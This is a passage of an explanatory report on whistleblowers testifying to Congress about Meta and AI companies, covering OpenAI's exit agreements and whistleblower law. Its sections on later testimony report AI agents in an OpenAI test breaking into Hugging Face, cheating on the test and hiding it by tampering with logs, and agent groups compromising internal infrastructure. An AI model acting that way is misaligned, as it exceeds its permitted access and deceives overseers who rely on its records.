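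The two sides paused the arbitration for mediation but did not resolve the dispute. In March 2026 Meta told a second arbitrator that she had broken the order by speaking at British events about subjects such as digital warfare and artificial intelligence. According to her complaint, she had not mentioned Meta or the book at any of them, and Meta relied on what other people there had said, displayed or advertised. Meta asked for $1,500 for each violation, plus its legal fees and her income from the events. The arbitrator put off a decision. In April he said she would probably break the order by making any appearance that she should know would encourage sales of the book.

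On May 31 she sat silently on a panel at the Hay literary festival in Wales, where the organizers had agreed not to sell her book. Meta still asked for further penalties, arguing that her silence had drawn attention to the book and that the other panelists were critics of the company. It also wanted her to disclose her public appearances in advance.

She sued Meta in a California federal court on June 25. She mainly argues that the order violates the First Amendment by restraining her speech before anyone has found it unlawful. This argument may be hard to win because the First Amendment limits the government. Meta and the arbitrator are private, so she argues further that a court would violate the amendment by enforcing the order. Her suit also relies on a 2022 federal law that frees people from arbitration agreements in disputes about sexual harassment, which her book alleges.

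Most details of these later disputes come from her side. According to *Fortune*, Meta maintains that she broke her agreement and that the book is full of inaccuracies. An arbitrator was due to hear the full case in October 2026. In early December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still living under the order. She had written in *The Guardian* the week before that she feared bankruptcy.

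### Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage on virtual reality

Sattizahn and Savage accused Meta of interfering with research on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Savage had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn thanked five other current and former Meta researchers who had taken part in the disclosure, which included internal documents. Their involvement makes the disclosure harder to dismiss as the complaint of one resentful employee.

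Their most specific allegation concerned an interview in Germany. According to PBS (2025), Sattizahn said a teenage boy told him that strangers had sexually propositioned the boy and his younger brother through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left out the boy's account.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. It told Fox News that it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies since the start of 2022 on issues including youth safety and well-being. Both sides could be right, because Meta could have approved many studies and still suppressed the worst findings in some of them. Meta also said privacy rules required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn called the company's answers "dishonest,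 at best" in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). The best way to test the two explanations would be to check the family's consent forms and any written instructions about the recording.

This case also showed a limit of Haugen's method, which worked because Facebook's researchers had recorded their findings in documents she could read. If a company stops a study or deletes an interview, the most important document may not exist, and an insider can only describe what should have been in it.

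Eight days after the hearing, Marsha Blackburn and senators of both parties used a letter rather than a subpoena to ask Zuckerberg for all of Meta's internal research on safety risks to children under 13, according to her office's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025).

### Why Congress did not legislate

The Judiciary Committee could hear these witnesses but could do little to turn their testimony into law. The Senate Commerce Committee handles most consumer protection and privacy bills, and the majority leader decides which bills reach the floor. At Béjar's hearing, the Judiciary Committee's chair, Dick Durbin, complained that six bills it had approved on child sexual abuse and similar issues were still "waiting for a day on the calendar", according to Vote Smart. Each hearing also raised a different problem, so a bill addressing Zatko's testimony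 would have done nothing about the problems Béjar described.

Durbin blamed the power of technology companies. So did the Republican Josh Hawley, who called their lobby the most powerful in Congress (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Questions Facebook Whistleblower on Big Tech's Rampant Child Exploitation Problems*, 2023). Meta alone spent more than $19 million on federal lobbying that year. The lobbying probably mattered, but we can't tell from the spending which votes it changed, and senators have reason to blame lobbyists for their own leaders' choices. Durbin's party controlled the Senate calendar at the time. Some opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act also came from privacy and civil rights groups, which feared it would lead to censorship.

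Members of both parties agreed that the companies had behaved badly, but they disagreed about the remedy. When Zatko testified, a House committee had already voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill with data security requirements. California Democrats objected that it would override their state's law, and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Zatko's evidence concerned Twitter's servers and staff, so it could not settle either dispute, and the bill did not pass.

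A narrower bill, the REPORT Act, did become law, in May 2024. It requires platforms to notify a national clearinghouse of child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. The Senate passed it about five weeks after Béjar's hearing, but its sponsors had introduced it nine months before he testified, so he can at most have helped it pass.

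## Former AI company insiders before Congress, 2024 to 2026

On September 17, 2024, ten months after hearing Arturo Béjar, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology heard four people who had worked at companies that develop AI. Richard Blumenthal still chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office. Many executives had already testified, and Hawley said they always seemed to have a financial interest in what they said. The new witnesses had left the companies they described, and they testified under oath. None attached an internal company document to their written statements.

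Blumenthal and Hawley had already published an outline of the law they wanted in September 2023. It would license companies developing high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body, require labels on AI-generated material and make companies liable for harm. Two witnesses endorsed parts of the outline in their statements, and a third praised the senators for working on it.

### The four witnesses

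Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, served from 2021 to November 2023 on the board of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She left after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human. She wrote that many of the people building it thought it could be extremely dangerous, but that competition pushed them to move fast. She asked Congress to require more disclosure from AI developers, support outside audits and protect whistleblowers. She also wanted clearer liability rules, more research on measuring AI's abilities and risks, and more technical experts in government.

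William Saunders worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, researching how people might understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he accused the company of repeatedly putting product releases ahead of rigorous testing. He called for outside testing of AI systems before and after release, an independent regulator, and a government office that employees could safely contact with concerns.

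Margaret Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team. Google fired her in February 2021, and by the time of the hearing she worked at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She mainly complained that developers knew too little about their training data. Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, recalled showing an AI system photographs of a huge explosion at an oil depot in 2015, while she was at Microsoft. The system commented on how great the explosion was, because its training data consisted largely of cheerful captions. She asked for research grants, mandatory documentation of data and risks, and more support for whistleblowers.

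David Evan Harris worked at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He was on the Responsible AI team and the Civic Integrity team, whose breakup had prompted Frances Haugen to seek outside pressure on the company. Neither team still existed when he testified. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, argued that voluntary promises fail because a less careful competitor takes business from the companies that keep them. He wanted companies to be liable for their AI products and to put hard-to-remove marks in AI-generated content.

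The four witnesses disagreed about AGI. Mitchell told the senators that she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean in a machine, and that she preferred systems built for particular tasks. Harris, a sociologist by training, had found it hard to decide whether AI might wipe out humanity. But at conferences he had met researchers who feared it might, and found that they wanted nearly the same laws as he did. That agreement made the hearing more useful to Blumenthal, who could argue for licensing and liability without settling when AGI would arrive.

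### What they saw, inferred and predicted

| Witness | Saw | Inferred | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | How fragile OpenAI's internal safeguards were when money was at stake | Companies under market pressure cannot fully account for the public's interests | Human-level AI in the next decade or two is a real possibility |
| Saunders | Security flaws that would have let employees steal GPT-4; release dates chosen before the safety work | OpenAI did not make security a priority | AGI is plausible in as little as three years |
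| Mitchell | Promotions at Google that rewarded launching products | What a model learns from its data largely explains how it behaves | Better study of training data would let developers foresee harms |
| Harris | A Facebook employee who avoided safety teams because their work was hard to show in a performance review | Self-regulation does not work | Realistic live deepfakes and automated sexual extortion are coming |

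The witnesses gave few firsthand details. Blumenthal asked Toner the basis for her remark about fragile safeguards, and she cited two incidents already reported in the press, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. In the first, Microsoft released GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, had described the episode to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed it, so this claim was better corroborated than almost any other at the hearing. The second incident, a rushed launch of a later model, happened after Toner had left OpenAI's board.

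She also told Hawley that she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. He quoted Altman's earlier assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing any new system. Toner replied that this could be accurate, but she thought the real issue was how much testing was enough and who decided. Unlike the tobacco scientists, who had contradicted their former employers on a question of fact, Toner was objecting to a standard that OpenAI had set for itself, and no law specified how much testing the company had to do.

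The most consistent firsthand evidence concerned careers. Mitchell said that nobody gets promoted for preventing bad headlines. At Google, she and her colleagues had introduced "model cards", documents that record what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, partly because employees could get credit for launching them. Harris had heard of people being asked to prove that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. Saunders said OpenAI resisted security measures that might slow its researchers. These accounts from three companies fit together well, although the subcommittee had picked only witnesses critical of the industry.

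### Could employees have stolen GPT-4?

Saunders's most alarming factual claim was that for "long periods of time" OpenAI had security flaws that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without paying to train it and could remove its safeguards. Saunders was especially worried about theft by foreign governments.

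Saunders did not say that anyone had stolen a model or that an outsider could have stolen one without an employee's access. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and Saunders left 18 months later, so any flaw that exposed GPT-4 and that he knew about firsthand must have existed during those 18 months. His statement did not explain how he learned of the flaws, whether he reported them or when OpenAI fixed them.

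The only document he attached was a public letter from June 2024 in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to warn people about risks. The letter did not mention GPT-4's security. No senator asked him about the claim during the hearing, though the committee could probably have settled it by checking security audits, access records and reports of software flaws.

Other evidence gave some support to his broader complaint. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the same research team as Saunders, had warned the board in a memo that the company's security was inadequate. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024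 and disputed his description of its security. Neither his memo nor the break-in proved that hundreds of employees could have copied GPT-4.

Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. The day before he testified, the company announced plans to further restrict access to internal information and to add round-the-clock security staff. These plans don't show that OpenAI had serious flaws, because any company growing as quickly would make them.

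Evidence from 2026 is also indirect. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that OpenAI had lost control of several groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that at least one group had "seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure". So the company's defenses against inside attacks were still weak two years after Saunders testified. But the attackers were AI systems far more capable than GPT-4, and Kokotajlo did not say that they could have taken a model.

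Saunders's account is therefore plausible but unproven, though it was widely repeated. TechTarget included it in its report on the hearing, and a commentary in Time used it to argue for mandatory security rules, but neither added evidence that the flaws had existed.

### Saunders's forecast of AGI

Saunders also told the senators that someone could plausibly build AGI "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 percent or more, but said it would probably take longer.

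Saunders offered no internal forecast or research to support this. His main example was o1, a model OpenAI had publicly announced a few days earlier. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. He had spent years training for that contest in high school. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version of the model trained for the contest scored around the middle of the field under the normal limit of 50 attempts per problem, and reached a gold-medal score only when allowed 10,000. Nobody at the hearing pointed this out. Another OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score under the normal limit in 2025, about a year after he testified.

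OpenAI had little reason to dispute the forecast, because its chief executive was making a similar one. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from Toner's research center at Georgetown, quotes Altman as saying that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Altman's agreement is weak corroboration, since a company that needs billions of dollars from investors benefits from saying a breakthrough is close.

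Two years after Saunders testified, Kokotajlo told senators that AI was writing almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the companies were also starting to train AI to do the whole research process, but that it was unclear when they would succeed. Saunders used "AGI" to mean AI that could do most of the jobs people can do, and an AI that writes code still falls short of that.

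His warnings about how AI might behave have proved more accurate. In 2024 he said that future systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own and find new ways to hide misbehavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell had worked when she testified beside him. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described the attack to the Senate. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also cheated on the test and spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. Although OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, the agents had gone well beyond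 their instructions.

If AGI has not arrived by September 2027, that will be only weak evidence that Saunders's probabilities were unreasonable. Suppose a skeptic had put the chance of a catastrophically dangerous system within three years at 1 percent, rather than Saunders's 10 percent. Three years without one would be 99 percent likely if the skeptic was right and 90 percent likely if Saunders was, so that outcome would only slightly favor the skeptic. The claim about access controls at one company in 2023 is much easier for Congress to test, but senators did not pursue it.

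### Insiders who testified later

Few AI insiders appear to have testified to Congress in the two years after the hearing. Toner testified again in May 2025, before a House Judiciary subcommittee examining trade secret theft. She argued that the government should help AI companies protect their technology and also monitor what they were building. Her first proposal addressed the danger Saunders had raised.

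Kokotajlo testified on September 30, 2026, at a hearing on "rogue" AI agents held by a Senate homeland security subcommittee, which Hawley now chaired. Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI had included forecasting the future of AI, and he had resigned in 2024, partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. If they did, he argued, people would have to rely on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing.

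He asked for much more openness about incidents and for companies to spend less of their computing power on automating research. He said recent estimates put that share at around half for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he suggested 10 percent as an example of a limit. Congress could check whether a company had complied with such a limit if it could see the company's records.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he had no inside knowledge of the Hugging Face attack. To describe current work at the company, he quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher there, who wrote that he now barely looked at raw code. Painter could say more about the attack because METR had investigated it. But Kokotajlo said METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents and had spent just six days on OpenAI's premises.

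Current employees may be the best source on the other incidents, and some had already spoken to reporters. One told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while", according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank. A committee can use such anonymous remarks to decide what to look for, but its members cannot question the person who made them.

Hawley invited Altman to the September hearing, but Altman declined. Hawley could not subpoena him without a vote or the agreement of the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim.

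Some former insiders advised Congress less formally. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for members of both parties on September 16, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google in 2023.

Other recently departed employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind testified to the New York City Council on October 5 (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified at the same hearing, so council members could question the companies directly. They could not say how large the risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). The 2024 Senate hearing had no company witnesses, so senators could not question OpenAI about Saunders's accusations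 on the spot.

### What changed after the hearing

Two bills from 2025 resemble what the witnesses had requested. In May a group of senators introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, as Toner, Saunders and Mitchell had urged. In September Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them to a federal testing program before release. Saunders had requested similar outside testing, but the two senators had published their outline for AI legislation a year before they heard from him, and at the hearing Blumenthal said a bill would be ready very soon. The witnesses probably did more to strengthen the senators' case than to change the senators' minds.

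It is hard to trace any change at OpenAI to the hearing. Before Saunders testified, the company had already changed the exit agreements he criticized and announced its new security measures. In October 2024 it closed another team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI.

The attack on Hugging Face got a faster response from Congress. Seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, Senator Blumenthal wrote to the company about its agents and said he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The next day, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the Senate was investigating OpenAI. Anthropic insiders had issued public warnings that same week. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat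 who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

The best argument that the 2024 testimony mattered is that it prepared some senators for these events. It put the companies' private expectations about AGI into a sworn public record, and it gave Congress a list of modest measures that people with very different fears could support. At the 2024 hearing, Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI's safety procedures were adequate, and at the 2026 hearing he asked why AI companies should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause. Toner and Harris had both recommended clearer liability rules.

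The argument that the testimony changed little is stronger so far. In October 2026, Izaguirre described Congress as inactive on AI. A few days earlier, President Trump had signed an agreement that relied on voluntary steps by the companies, the approach Harris had warned senators against. Kokotajlo was still asking for the openness that Toner and Saunders had requested two years before.

Senators also repeated an old debate about China. In 2024 Toner had called competition with China an "all-purpose excuse" for not regulating, and pointed out that China was already regulating its AI companies quite heavily. At the 2026 hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Another senator, Ruben Gallego, asked why China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

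## OpenAI's exit agreements and the power of contracts to silence witnesses

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. It withdrew the threat within days of the first press report. William Saunders, who testified that September, might have put his stake in OpenAI at risk if he had testified before the withdrawal. Insiders still owe OpenAI confidentiality, as Helen Toner reminded Josh Hawley at the hearing. US law is unclear on whether a company can enforce that duty when insiders speak to Congress voluntarily.

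A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from revealing a company's confidential information. A nondisparagement agreement bars a person from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true or based on public information. Someone who has signed only an NDA may say in public that OpenAI is reckless, as long as they don't support the claim with an internal test result, but a nondisparagement agreement would forbid the claim itself.

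### The terms disclosed in May 2024

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms in mid-May 2024. Her article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, said that the exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. This helps explain why outsiders had not heard of it.

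OpenAI paid its employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units "vested" once an employee had worked long enough to own them, and companies do not normally take vested equity back. But OpenAI's paperwork gave departing employees 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose even their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, but the document they received also contained the lifelong ban on criticism, a secrecy clause and a requirement to take disputes to private arbitration.

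OpenAI gave some employees only seven days to sign, although it allowed more time when they objected. It also reminded some of them that it could exclude them from the occasional sales that let employees turn their units into cash. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Sam Altman apologized on May 18 and said he had not known about the provision. Four days later, Vox published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI sweeping powers over employees' equity. He may have signed them without studying every clause, so his signature does not prove that he was lying. In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to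 Anthropic, a competitor.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Time put the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. Losing it would have left them with at most about $350,000.

In return he kept the right to criticize OpenAI, but he still had no right to reveal its secrets, because the duty of confidentiality he accepted when he joined applied whether or not he signed anything on leaving. He was prepared to give up $2 million to be free to state his opinions and discuss public facts.

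Most people would find that a bad bargain, even with a good lawyer. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that OpenAI could cancel the units. An employee with $2 million at stake still faces an expected loss of $200,000, before legal fees. The public gets most of the benefit if the employee speaks, and signing costs the employee nothing that day.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it had never canceled vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz noted an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior employees are more likely to have negotiated such terms and may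 also know the most.

The release was weaker than it sounded. OpenAI told some people that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received a message that released him from the ban on criticism but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He thought he could not announce that he was free to speak, so he asked OpenAI for permission, which it gave.

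### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

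1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
3. They would let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

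OpenAI had already mostly dropped its ban on criticism. The last principle was much more controversial because it would override NDAs. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and warned that colleagues would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues had asked her about ethical concerns before a launch, knowing she might delay it, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

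Achiam had a point about trust, but the principle was narrower than he suggested. The signers accepted that employees should first use an anonymous channel if an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company could therefore make public disclosures much less likely by building a channel that worked. But the principle left open who would decide whether a channel had failed, and employees and companies would often disagree.

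### The complaint to the SEC

The following month, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts violated existing law. They cited Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

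According to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), OpenAI's ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and present employees about their rights.

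The theory had good precedents. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards, so being private did not exempt OpenAI from the rule. But the rule protects only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it would not cover a warning to a senator about a dangerous model. The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the complaint.

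Whistleblowers also gave a copy of the lawyers' letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised contracts. He also asked how many times since the start of 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The answer could have shown whether the consent clause had stopped anyone. Grassley was then in the minority and could not issue a subpoena himself.

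### What a contract can and cannot forbid

A company has its strongest case against an insider who goes to the press. NDAs that protect real business secrets are generally lawful, but a judge may refuse to enforce a promise of silence if the harm to the public clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Judges usually refuse on this ground when the promise would hide a crime, and are much more likely to enforce a promise to keep quiet about a risky but legal product.

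Voluntary talks with congressional staff are harder to classify. No federal statute cancels NDAs for everyone who approaches Congress, so an insider might have to argue that enforcing the contract would harm the public. That argument would have support from *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), in which a federal appeals court stopped a drug company from enforcing settlements in which employees had promised not to assist the agency that investigates job discrimination. The court thought it would be peculiar to make the agency subpoena people who were willing to talk.

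A congressional committee could make the same argument about its own witnesses. But the court was protecting an agency's power to enforce a particular law, and a company could argue that a conversation with a senator's aide is further removed from law enforcement. The outcome would probably depend on what the insider disclosed. An account of skipped safety tests would be easier to defend than a full description of how to train a model.

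The same uncertainty applies to a witness who accepts an invitation to a public hearing, where competitors can listen too. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids contract terms that waive a person's right to testify when a legislature has asked for the testimony in writing, but only if the testimony is about alleged crimes or sexual harassment. The law may not apply to Congress.

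A subpoena puts the witness in a much stronger position, because a private contract does not excuse disobeying it. Many NDAs allow disclosures the law requires, sometimes on condition that the witness notifies the company first. A company that threatened a witness to prevent the testimony could face charges of obstructing Congress or witness tampering.

The subpoena protects only the disclosures the committee demands, so the witness can't safely repeat the same secrets to a reporter. It may also come too late, because the insider has the least protection in the private conversations before it.

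Federal trade secret law offers another defense. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 has given people immunity from federal and state trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

An engineer might find that hundreds of colleagues could copy a company's best model, much as Saunders described. If the engineer thinks the company has lied to the government about its security, the immunity should cover a confidential report to a federal investigator. It probably also covers a report to a senator, though the statute does not mention Congress. If the security is merely poor and no law requires better, the engineer has no suspected violation to report. Describing the flaw at a televised hearing would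 not meet the requirement that a report be made "in confidence." The company could still sue for breach of contract over a report that meets every condition, because the statute names only trade secret claims. The statute also does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence.

### Arbitration and the cost of speaking

An arbitration clause cannot bind Congress or a regulator, since neither signed it, and a court can refuse to enforce an award that violates clear public policy. But courts review arbitrators' decisions very narrowly, and an arbitrator can act within days, as the order against Sarah Wynn-Williams showed. Arbitration also helps keep the law unclear, because when companies and former employees settle their disputes privately, judges rarely get to decide whether an NDA can stop someone from talking to Senate staff.

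Fear of a ruinous lawsuit may therefore keep an insider quiet about something a court would have let them say. Insiders who hold equity have even more to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Former employees have had fewer chances to sell their shares. In at least two of its early share sales, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each but limited former employees to $2 million.

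OpenAI no longer uses equity to keep former employees quiet as openly as it did before May 2024. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left in July 2026, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares he could not sell until after the company's stock market debut and a further waiting period. Such waiting periods are ordinary, and Ho still publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued within a day of leaving. His case is encouraging, but criticizing the industry's finances is less sensitive than revealing a safety failure.

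Fear of losing money was not the only reason people stayed silent. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's exit agreement and later founded the AI testing group METR, wrote that the risk of a financial penalty had never influenced her. She wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. In a field with few large employers, a researcher who breaks an NDA may lose access to the most advanced models even if nobody sues, and no court can order other companies to trust that researcher again.

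### Reasons for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A rival could copy a training method that cost millions of dollars to develop. A description of an unfixed security flaw could help a foreign government steal a model, and the details of a test for biological weapons risk could help someone build a weapon. Employees may also see customers' private conversations. Even a well-meaning insider may misjudge which details are dangerous to disclose.

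These reasons justify careful NDAs but do little to justify a lifelong ban on criticism. A former employee can say that managers ignored safety warnings without revealing a training method or a security flaw. The reasons also do not require secrecy from everyone, since a committee can hear sensitive evidence in closed session.

A dispute in the fall of 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company is protecting a secret or hiding an embarrassment. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. At least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure and could help an attacker. But one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said he had been the company's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face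 attack.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the firings as evidence that letting companies oversee themselves is dangerous. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Whether the disclosure was justified depends on what the researchers shared and why.

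### The companies' current policies

The main frontier AI companies have all moved away from banning criticism, though to different degrees:

| Company | Agreements with new or departing employees | Older agreements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said in 2024 that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork | Released most former employees, but not those with mutual agreements |
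| Anthropic | Promised in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed | Said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Has begun removing the clause from new contracts | Has left the clause in place but says it does not plan to enforce it after people leave |

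Google DeepMind employees drew public attention to the company's clause in November 2026, when they petitioned managers to remove it. Google said it had always encouraged open discussion of safety. But one employee told *The Washington Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people," according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The dispute was in London, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). English law voids contract terms that block legally protected disclosures, but it sets stricter conditions for public warnings than for reports to a regulator.

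Anthropic's promise is the clearest of the three about safety, because it also lets people reveal that a clause exists. OpenAI's covers criticism of any kind but excludes people with mutual agreements. Neither promise allows former employees to publish confidential information. In October 2024 OpenAI also published a policy on raising concerns, affirming employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. An employee who wants to brief a senator's staff must still work out whether the law protects that conversation.

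A waiver for a named witness, like the one Philip Morris gave Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele in 1994, would remove much of the doubt.

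## Whistleblower laws for AI employees

A company can release an employee from a confidentiality agreement and still fire that employee for speaking. In most of the United States, employers may dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, so an AI employee who reports a concern can be fired unless a statute protects that report. Most whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct, a limit that the "Right to Warn" letter criticized. Shortening safety tests or releasing a model that a company's own researchers distrust may be legal.

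One federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but it covers only government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that private-sector protections mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of violations. Congress has tended to fill the gaps one industry at a time, as it did for aircraft manufacturers in 2020, but it has not yet done so for AI.

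### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

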